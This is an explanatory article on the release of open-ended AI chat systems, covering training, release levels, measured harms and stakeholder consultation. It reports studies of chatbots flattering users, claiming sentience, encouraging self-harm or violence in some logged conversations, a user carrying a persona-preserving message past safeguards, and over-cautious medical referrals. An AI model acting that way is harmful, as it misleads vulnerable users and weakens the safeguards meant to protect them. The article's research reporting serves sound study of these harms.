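# Releasing open-ended AI chat systems: harm, disclosure, consultation and the ethics of the decision

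## What open-ended chat systems are and what releasing one involves

An open-ended chat system is an AI system that converses on any subject, without a fixed task. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. People use them to draft letters, revise for exams, write software, ask about a rash or talk through a divorce, sometimes in one sitting. Older research papers use the term "open-domain chatbot" for such a system.

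Releasing an open-ended chat system means giving people outside the developer access to it, whether through a small demo, a public product, a paid programming interface or a file to download. Critics have faulted developers for releasing systems with unclear safeguards, telling users too little and not consulting the people affected. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, including model training, filters around the model, account rules and human review. The people affected include many who never use the product, such as teachers marking essays that pupils wrote with it.

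Unlike an open-ended chat system, a restaurant's booking assistant handles only the requests its designers have listed, such as booking a table, changing the time or cancelling. The designers also specify what details each request needs. The software tries to match each message to one of these types of request, which engineers call intents, and answers with prepared wording, so the designers can read every reply before launch. If a customer writes about chest pain, which fits no intent, the software asks them to rephrase.

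An open-ended system has no such list. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, describe "end-to-end" models, which learn to produce a reply directly from a user's words, without a separate step to classify the request. Developers don't have to label the training data by intent, so they can train on enormous amounts of text. But nobody can look up in advance what the system will reply.

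Developers still sell both kinds. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Decisions, a service in which a business supplies a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI picks one. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) also describes the launch of Dots, an open-ended, always-on assistant that connects to a user's other apps and keeps working in the background. An assistant of this sort can act on a bad answer as well as give one.

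### How developers build one

Building a chat system starts with pre-training. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program repeatedly has the model predict the next word or word fragment in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The chat models that Dinan and colleagues studied learned from Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. Today's models learn from a far larger share of the web, along with books and computer code. The training text includes abuse and stereotypes, which models can amplify as well as copy.

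A model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller, chosen set of good conversations, a step called fine-tuning. Then comes training on preferences. Human raters, or another AI model working from written guidelines, see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$. In the standard version, the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

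$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one reply leads by a point, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. The result depends on what the raters liked, so if they liked hearing that they were right, the model learns to agree with people. This training makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't give the model rules it cannot break.

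The finished model is wrapped in two more layers, a system prompt and then a set of filters. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may give the model a name, a tone and a list of subjects to handle carefully. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and a business that builds on someone else's model normally writes its own. The filters are often classifiers, which are separate models that label a message or reply, for example as safe or unsafe. Dinan and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Xu and others compared several ways to stop a chatbot producing offensive replies, including cleaning the training data and blocking listed words. The most successful method used a classifier to check both the user's message and the model's reply, and substituted a canned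 response if either looked offensive.

In a 2018 study by Bickmore and others, a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that they were taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri treated this as a reminder request and set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that they could drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

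Suppose the same question goes to an open-ended chat system:

- Account rules come first. They may have kept a child off the service, or put a teenager on a stricter setting.
- An input classifier may label the message as medical and trigger a stock reply, which is what Xu and others built for requests of this kind.
- If the message gets through, the system prompt may tell the model to name dangerous drug combinations plainly and to suggest a pharmacist.
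- The model's training largely determines whether the reply says that alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing.
- An output classifier can check the draft before the user sees it.
- Afterwards the user can report the reply, and a human reviewer can look at it.

None of these is enough alone. A stock reply that the system cannot give medical advice would pass every filter but wouldn't tell the user that no amount of alcohol is safe with the painkiller. A classifier that reads one message at a time will probably miss the danger if the user mentioned the painkiller twenty messages ago and now asks only about drinks.

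### Why open-endedness is the root difficulty

Each of those layers depends on somebody having foreseen the kind of case that comes up. The designers of the booking assistant can foresee nearly every kind, but the developer of a chat system cannot list the subjects that will come up, the people who will raise them or the state those people will be in.

Cleaner training data only partly prevents offensive replies. Dinan and colleagues cite experiments by Cercas Curry and Rieser in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text but still responded to users' abuse with replies that could seem flirtatious or aggressive. The problem was the combination of message and reply. "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but offensive after a racist remark, so a list of forbidden sentences would not catch it.

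People also disagree about what "safe" means, and the answer can depend on who is listening. A research chatbot called Alana once read out a newspaper story saying that Santa Claus is definitely dead, which is fine for an adult but not for a six-year-old. "Please" makes an English request polite, but among close friends in Arabic-speaking cultures it can sound awkward or even rude. Some recreational drugs are legal in some countries but not in others. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that some cultures do not regard sexual content as unsafe in itself, that local law may still restrict it, and that a filter may fail to tell it from ordinary nudity. These standards also change over time.

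Dinan and colleagues conclude that developers should think of safety as resilience rather than the absence of risk. By resilience they mean the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. A developer could misuse the lack of agreement about what is safe to justify releasing anything, but the disagreement has limits. The researchers note that bad advice in a dangerous situation often does measurable harm, and the right answer about opioids and alcohol is the same in every culture. Uncertainty about values matters far more for conversations about jokes, politics and sex than for advice about overdoses.

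### Forms of release and how far each can be undone

If a developer cannot foresee every fault, it matters a good deal whether they can withdraw a release. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open.

The most closed option is to let nobody outside the developer use the system. Google researchers published a paper on their chat model Meena in 2020 but withheld even a demo, citing safety challenges. Scribner reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest flagship model, citing security concerns.

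With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and people use it through a website or an app. Both a demo for fifty invited testers and a product open to the public can work this way. The developer can block a user, change the system prompt, restore an earlier version or shut down the service. The developer can therefore withdraw access but can't undo its effects, since someone may already have followed the system's advice.

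A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send messages to the model. The developer still runs the servers, so it can track activity, limit how fast a customer sends requests and cut a customer off. However, that customer may have built a product on the model, and cutting it off would also disrupt the product's users, who do not know whose model it is.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can weaken or remove the content filters. Ordinary computers cannot run the largest models, which is some obstacle, but people can rent the computing power. Restricting the download to approved people does not help much, because any one of them can pass the file on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, opened a hosted version first and meant to publish the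 weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data and code. One example is BLOOM, a language model built by a research community of more than 1,000 people. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a review before each. Solaiman counts it as a separate level, though it is perhaps better seen as a timetable that can apply to any of the others. For example, OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

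Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one behind a website, but nobody can undo the release once people have downloaded the model.

Most people know these systems as hosted products, which can have very large numbers of users. ChatGPT opened in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so growth since the early days is even steeper than these figures suggest. OpenAI passed one billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. In early December the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users,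 over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

These figures may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The researchers counted separate logins and, for visitors who had not logged in, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even if the number of people is much lower than the figures suggest, it is still in the hundreds of millions, and one in a thousand of them would be hundreds of thousands of people.

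### A framework for deciding on a release

In 2021, before that public existed, Dinan and colleagues, most of them at Facebook and Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, wrote the best-known early framework for releasing a chat system. It was meant for research groups that had trained a chat model and were wondering what to do with it. The framework draws on value-sensitive design, a method in which designers work out what the people concerned consider important and take it into account throughout the design process.

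They worked through eight topics using two imaginary cases. Both start from the same model, which has several billion weights and was trained mainly on English conversations from the internet. In the first case, the team wants to publish the weights so that other academics can reproduce the work and build on it. In the second, the team also wants to put a small demo on a website.

| Topic | What the team works out | Publishing the weights | Opening a small demo |
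|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the release is for, who benefits, and what else people might do with it | Other academics reproduce the work; someone might also build a product on it | The team studies how people talk to the system, with their consent, or shows the public what it can and cannot do |
| Audience | Who will use it, how many, and how well they know its limits | Numbers are hard to predict; most users will know machine learning | The team sets the number; users may know little about the technology |
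| Envisioned impact | Possible benefits and harms | Review what followed from similar work; ask how a science fiction author would make a dystopia of it | The same exercise |
| Impact investigation | Whether tests bear those expectations out | Estimate how often, and when, the model misbehaves | The same, plus a trial with a few people who resemble the intended audience |
| Wider viewpoints | What people outside the team can see that it cannot | Talk to researchers or potential users elsewhere, or hold a workshop | Gather feedback from the trial users |
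| Policies | Which rules would protect the benefits and limit the harms | A restrictive licence, release on request, or staged release | A password, a minimum age, a cap on users, and the power to withdraw access |
| Transparency | What users need to know before they decide to use it | A model card, meaning a structured summary of uses and limits, with test results | A short notice: who runs it, what it is for, what could go wrong, and that it is not a person |
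| Feedback | How people report problems, and how reports change the model | A public page for reporting faults, which the team monitors | A way to report problems within the chat page |

The topics depend on one another. A team tests for the harms it has imagined, so any harm it misses in the third topic goes untested in the fourth. The right policies depend on the audience, and Dinan and colleagues say that a team should decide differently for tens of users than for millions.

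The form of release also determines how much a team can do about a fault it discovers later. A team running a demo can close the page the same day. A team that has published its model's weights can release a better version, but the faulty one stays on other people's machines, so almost everything depends on what the team does before release.

The framework sets no threshold that a model must meet before release, so two careful teams could work through all eight topics with the same model and reach opposite decisions. Its designers did not mean it to be prescriptive, or to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances, and they warned against deciding on imagined harms alone. This much discretion may be acceptable for a university laboratory releasing a demo to a few hundred people, but it is harder to accept for a company that earns money by releasing models.

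*Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) is a later version by the same seven researchers, written for practitioners. It came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

The 2021 cases leave out much of what now makes release difficult. Neither involves a competitor about to launch first, paying customers who will object if the system changes, or another company between the developer and the user. Both treat release largely as one decision, followed by updates if feedback warrants them. But a commercial developer may change its model, system prompt and filters many times a year, and each change can introduce new faults for people who already rely on the product. Dinan and colleagues also exclude some harms from their scope, including leaks of personal information and systems that work worse for some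 groups.

The paper recommends seeking wider viewpoints, including those of communities that stand to be affected. But in its worked cases, the team talks only to researchers and to actual or potential users. It doesn't consult the teacher with the pile of essays, for example.

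## How these systems harm people

A chat system can produce harmful content itself, respond badly to something harmful the user said, or give unsafe advice where safety depends on expertise. Dinan and colleagues call these the instigator, yea-sayer and impostor effects. Most cases that have become known since 2021 fit one of them, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers assign people at random to different systems, or send many systems the same message. Nobody can ethically run such an experiment on suicide or psychosis, so the only evidence on the most serious harms comes from chat logs, doctors' notes and news reports. Researchers can use these to establish what a system wrote to someone, but it is much harder to tell how the words affected that person.

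### Harmful content from the system itself

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in March 2016 and soon shut it down because it produced abuse, including a message that feminists should all burn in hell. Tay is the standard example of the instigator effect. Users had provoked Tay, but a chatbot can also learn abusive language from its training text.

If a chatbot's training text often puts insults near the name of a group, the chatbot becomes more likely to produce insults after that name, even if no one intended it. The pattern may appear only with certain users. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liu and others, which found that changing the gender of the pronouns in a message could flip the tone of a chatbot's reply, and that messages in African American English drew more offensive replies. A developer whose testers all write standard English would probably miss the problem with dialect.

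Sheng and others found in 2021 that giving a chatbot a different persona changed how much harmful content it produced. Businesses now routinely write a persona into the system prompt.

Cleaning the training text solves only part of the problem. In 2021 Solaiman and Dennison limited abusive output by fine-tuning a model on a small, carefully chosen set of texts, and developers now do something similar on a much larger scale. Recent studies of harm to users are mostly about systems agreeing with users too readily and giving bad advice. These faults are harder to train away because the system has to identify what kind of situation the user is in.

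### Agreement and flattery

The yea-sayer effect starts with something the user says. In a 2019 study, Lee and others sent sexist and racist remarks to Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. When told that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women :(".

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could only turn whatever users said back on them. Modern systems have much more to draw on, but they still tend to agree with users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, and preference training can produce it even when nobody wants it.

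Suppose raters compare two equally good replies, one of which takes the user's side, and 55% of them pick that one. The reward model will then give it a lead of about 0.2 points. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chat model from its starting point, using a setting written $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ means a looser limit. In the standard method, the highest-scoring result within that limit multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by

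$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds by about seven, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a large bias in the model, although real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly and developers can tell raters to mark flattery down.

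In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and downloadable models from Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. One set of test messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

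The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these posts, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be an average of such percentage-point gaps.

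These rates leave out replies that neither endorse nor criticise. For a typical model, they cover only 885 of the 3,027 replies to ordinary advice questions. They therefore show whether a model tends to endorse or criticise when it does either, which isn't quite the same as how often it flatters people.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version that took their side, and half to a version that did not. Afterwards, on a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair things.

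The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Telling them the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement, and it had as much effect in a neutral tone as in a warm one. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

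Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back. If developers train on ratings like these, they will get more sycophancy.

The experiments are good evidence that sycophantic advice changes what people think and intend, at least for a while. They don't show how long the change lasts or whether anyone lost a friend because of it. They also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. Part of the difference between the sycophantic and critical versions may therefore come from the critical one making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

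Most of the models in the survey are now well out of date, and developers have since tried to reduce the problem. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much. But the incentive Cheng and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the model.

### What happens in long conversations

A chat model normally reads the conversation so far each time it writes a reply. When it agrees with a strange idea, that agreement becomes part of the text it has to continue, and to stay consistent it has to agree again. After two hundred messages of shared fantasy, the system prompt is a small part of what the model reads. Geng and others found that models' answers to a moral dilemma and their use of software tools had changed substantially after only ten rounds of discussion.

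Starting a new conversation removes much of this, but users can carry it over. One user in a 2026 study of chat logs asked the chatbot for a "ritualistic message" that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into one conversation after another, improving it along the way.

That study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of them recruited through a support group for such users. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority judgment of human annotators 78% of the time. Two researchers also read every message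 the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and removed those flagged wrongly.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told the user that their ideas had grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". About a fifth of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient, and such claims were more common in longer conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times more likely than usual to express it back within three messages. It also became more likely to claim sentience. In exchanges like these, it can be hard to separate the instigator effect from the yea-sayer effect, because it is unclear whether the user or the system started it.

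The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In 56% of these cases the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, and in about 10% it encouraged or facilitated it. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of these cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a slip, since the detailed results give that figure for discouragement.)

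Most of the messages that the team could trace to a model came from GPT-4o, and about 12% came from GPT-5. Sycophancy and delusional content also appeared in conversations with GPT-5, but there was too little data to tell whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. The percentages can't be applied to ordinary users, because the team recruited people who had come to harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study shows what conversations look like when they go wrong, but not how often that happens.

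### Why a death after long conversations does not settle the cause

One of the 19 people in the study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. News outlets have reported other deaths at length, including those of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. The chatbots may have caused these deaths, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that they did.

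It is hard to tell whether conversations with a chatbot contributed to a user's death, because the same distress can produce both. A person who is becoming suicidal or psychotic may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot that will answer in the middle of the night. The long conversations could be a symptom of the illness, a cause of its worsening, or both.

ChatGPT has so many users that many would die by suicide soon after using it even if it had no effect on them. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 108,000 deaths a year, or about 2,000 a week. Some of these users' recent conversations would be about suicide, because people who are thinking about suicide talk about it.

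Existing case reports have no comparison group. Olsen and others searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have contributed to harm, but the notes can't show how those patients would have fared without one. Researchers need a comparison, which they could get by following heavy and light users with similar medical histories, or by checking whether new cases of psychosis become rarer after a developer makes a model less sycophantic.

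Details of a single case can still be evidence for or against the chatbot having caused the harm. The case for causation is somewhat stronger if the user had no history of delusions, if the chatbot introduced the false belief, and if the belief faded once the conversations stopped. It is much stronger if the chatbot supplied a method that the person then used.

Lack of proof doesn't mean the systems are safe, and chatbots quite plausibly contributed to some of these cases. Cheng and colleagues showed by experiment that agreeable replies change people's judgement in milder matters, and some psychological models of psychosis hold that uncritical agreement can harden an odd belief into a delusion. A developer doesn't need to settle the question before acting, because a reply that gives a suicidal person a method is a serious fault even if that person survives.

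### Unsafe advice that sounds expert

The alarm that Siri set for someone taking OxyContin is an early example of the impostor effect. Today's systems would probably recognise the question, but they can still answer it without knowing enough about the person. A doctor asks about age, other medicines and when the pain began before giving an opinion. A chat model can ask too, but it can also write a confident, well-organised reply based on only some of the facts, and that reply will look much the same as one based on all of them.

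In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people seek medical advice from AI chat systems. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and 1,298 UK adults each took on up to two of them as if they were the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

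When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action, but they did worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

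The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were right, and users were not good at picking the right ones.

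This study is the best evidence on the impostor effect because it tests people and systems together. But the participants were acting, so they had no pain or fear to make them pay attention. The team also collected its data in autumn 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the information a model can provide and what people get out of it.

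#### Tests of newer models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 medical cases and gave the system 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of 64 replies to emergencies, the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

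The widely covered finding that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies is based on 64 replies to four cases. These covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with textbook emergencies, such as a stroke, the system made no such errors in 128 replies.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the cases on six newer general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original test had required the system to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. With the same instructions, the newer models underrated the emergencies in 17% of replies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose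 to 50%. However, all of those supposed errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring system counted as the 24-to-48-hour option.

In a separate set of trials, the researchers changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option for an asthma case in none of 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. So neither the 52% in the original study nor the 17% is a reliable estimate of how often these systems miss an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not show that it is safe.

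Another result from the original study is harder to explain away because it concerns whether a safeguard appeared at all. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, it appeared in none. It appeared in only four of 14 such cases, and less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not.

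Advice can also be too cautious. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases from real people, giving each model every case ten times. The most accurate was o1-mini, a fairly old model, at 74%, and newer models were no better overall. Most of the errors were advice to see a doctor when the person could have stayed at home. When GPT-5.2 was set to reason before answering, 216 of its 217 errors recommended more urgent care than the case needed, which includes recommending an emergency room when an ordinary appointment would have done. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about how often the models miss them.

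None of these studies covers the models released later in 2026, and they measure answers or choices in invented situations rather than injuries. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 responses to incomplete descriptions of symptoms were correct. It notes that the researchers did not measure how often this led to a wrong diagnosis or late treatment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, another review, found that research on people's willingness to follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what they said they would do. The experiments show that these systems can mislead people about their health, but the number of people harmed as a result is unknown.

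### Measured benefits

A chat system that responds patiently at any hour can also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot among US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Users' symptoms improved significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list.

The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which may be the realistic alternative for someone who can't get a therapist. But people on the waiting list received nothing, so the trial can't show that the chatbot works better than a self-help book or a weekly call from a friendly stranger. The trial also tested a therapy chatbot, and the result may not apply to one that will talk about anything.

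In other studies, members of the public struggled to tell a chatbot's replies from a therapist's and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. Clinical psychologists judged a model's replies to Reddit posts about mental health to be as empathetic as those of other Reddit users. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a trial that measures symptoms, because people in the sycophancy experiments also gave high ratings to advice that made them behave worse.

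An average improvement can hide serious harm to a few people. If a trial has $n$ participants and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at the usual 95% confidence level). For a trial of 300 people, that is 1 in 100. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear in such a trial, yet it would affect 100,000 people among a billion users. The results of the therapy chatbot trial are therefore compatible with the logs of the 19 harmed users.

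### Dependence, privacy and people who never used the system

The three effects concern particular replies. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind drew up a broader list of 21 risks from language models, including leaks of private information, help with fraud and damage to the environment. Some of these broader harms build up over months or affect people who never used the system.

People can become dependent on a chatbot even when no single reply is wrong. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, come to feel that it has needs and emotions they must look after. Studies of short-term use have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness, but those studies don't establish whether the benefit lasts through months of heavy use, or whether heavy users would have been less lonely without the chatbot.

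*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomised trial that compared ways of talking to a chatbot and kinds of conversation. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so the link may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

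Language models can compromise privacy by memorising sensitive information in their training text. Researchers have extracted such information, and the people it concerns may never have used the system. Users also type in a great deal of information, and in 2021 Luda, a South Korean chatbot, was accused of exposing its users' personal information. Companion chatbots pose a particular problem because the intimate conversations that would make them better company are also the ones users would least want anyone else to read.

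Some people also get worse service than others. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex on ChatGPT Health's advice, but they could not rule out a difference large enough to matter. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that models gave different diagnoses and levels of urgency for the same symptoms depending on the patient's gender. The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, cheaper models that a company might build into a symptom checker. They used only one description, of a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, so the result may not hold for other complaints.

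Much of the harm can fall on people who never used the system. xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people who had not asked for them. One user in the chat logs came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and talked of killing the company's employees. If a chatbot sends thousands of people with colds to the doctor, other patients wait longer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, the chat made participants less likely to apologise to the person they had quarrelled with, who took no part in it.

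## Finding who will be affected and consulting them before release

Teachers had no part in the release of ChatGPT, but they were among the first to have to deal with it. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year, and within weeks students were handing in work it had written. Fortune (2023) reported that by the time schools opened in January, New York City, Los Angeles and other large districts were starting to block it on school devices.

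In February 2023 Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, criticised the launch of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure*. Many methods for making ethical decisions begin by identifying the people a decision will affect, and Raicu argued that OpenAI seemed to have left out students and educators. Raicu accepted that nobody can foresee every misuse of a product, but thought misuse in education was obvious. OpenAI could have talked to teachers and students first, or waited until it had a better tool for detecting AI-written text.

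In January 2023, two months after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that it was "engaging with educators in the United States" to learn what they were seeing in their classrooms. It had written a preliminary guide for them, and it invited teachers, parents and students to send feedback through a form. Its staff also took part in a seminar with educators at Stanford, according to the Stanford Accelerator for Learning (2023), and by September it had published a fuller guide, *Teaching with AI* (2023). The consultation OpenAI described publicly came after the launch. The January post does not mention any earlier contact with teachers, though OpenAI may have had private conversations.

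OpenAI presented this work as part of releasing models "in direct contact with affected communities", but Raicu thought the company needed a new definition of direct contact. An affected community is a group whose members bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it.

The same post introduced a classifier meant to tell AI-written text from human writing, and teachers could have helped with it. In OpenAI's tests it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose a school collects 100 essays, 20 of them written by ChatGPT. The classifier would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 that pupils wrote themselves, so most of the flagged pupils would be innocent. OpenAI warned people not to use it as their main evidence, and it may have done better on ordinary essays than on the "challenge set" used in the tests. But a teacher could have told OpenAI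 how a school was likely to treat the twelve flagged pupils. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

That failure also weakens part of Raicu's case. OpenAI considered it impossible to detect all AI-written text reliably, so waiting for a good detector might have taken years. Talking to teachers would have been much quicker. They could not have stopped pupils from cheating, but they could have asked for a launch in the summer holidays, or for a few months' warning to change how they set coursework.

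### How value-sensitive design works

Dinan and colleagues built their release framework on value-sensitive design, which researchers have been developing since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes three kinds of investigation that a team moves back and forth between while the design can still change.

Conceptual investigation is mostly thinking. The team lists the people the system might affect, how it might help or harm them, and which of their values, especially ethical ones, are at stake. These people include direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it, such as bus drivers whose passengers start using a new travel app.

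A list of indirect stakeholders has no natural end. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, especially where there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat. The team should be able to explain why it left a group out. It should also keep its own values separate from the project's. The designers of one city-planning simulation favoured environmental protection, but the project was supposed to treat economic development even-handedly, so they set up regular reviews to check that it did.

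In an empirical investigation, the team studies real people through methods such as interviews, surveys and observation. Interviewers ask whether a feature is acceptable and why. Researchers working on heart implant security showed patients rough models of possible safeguards, including a tattoo of the device's password, and ruled out the approaches that patients found objectionable.

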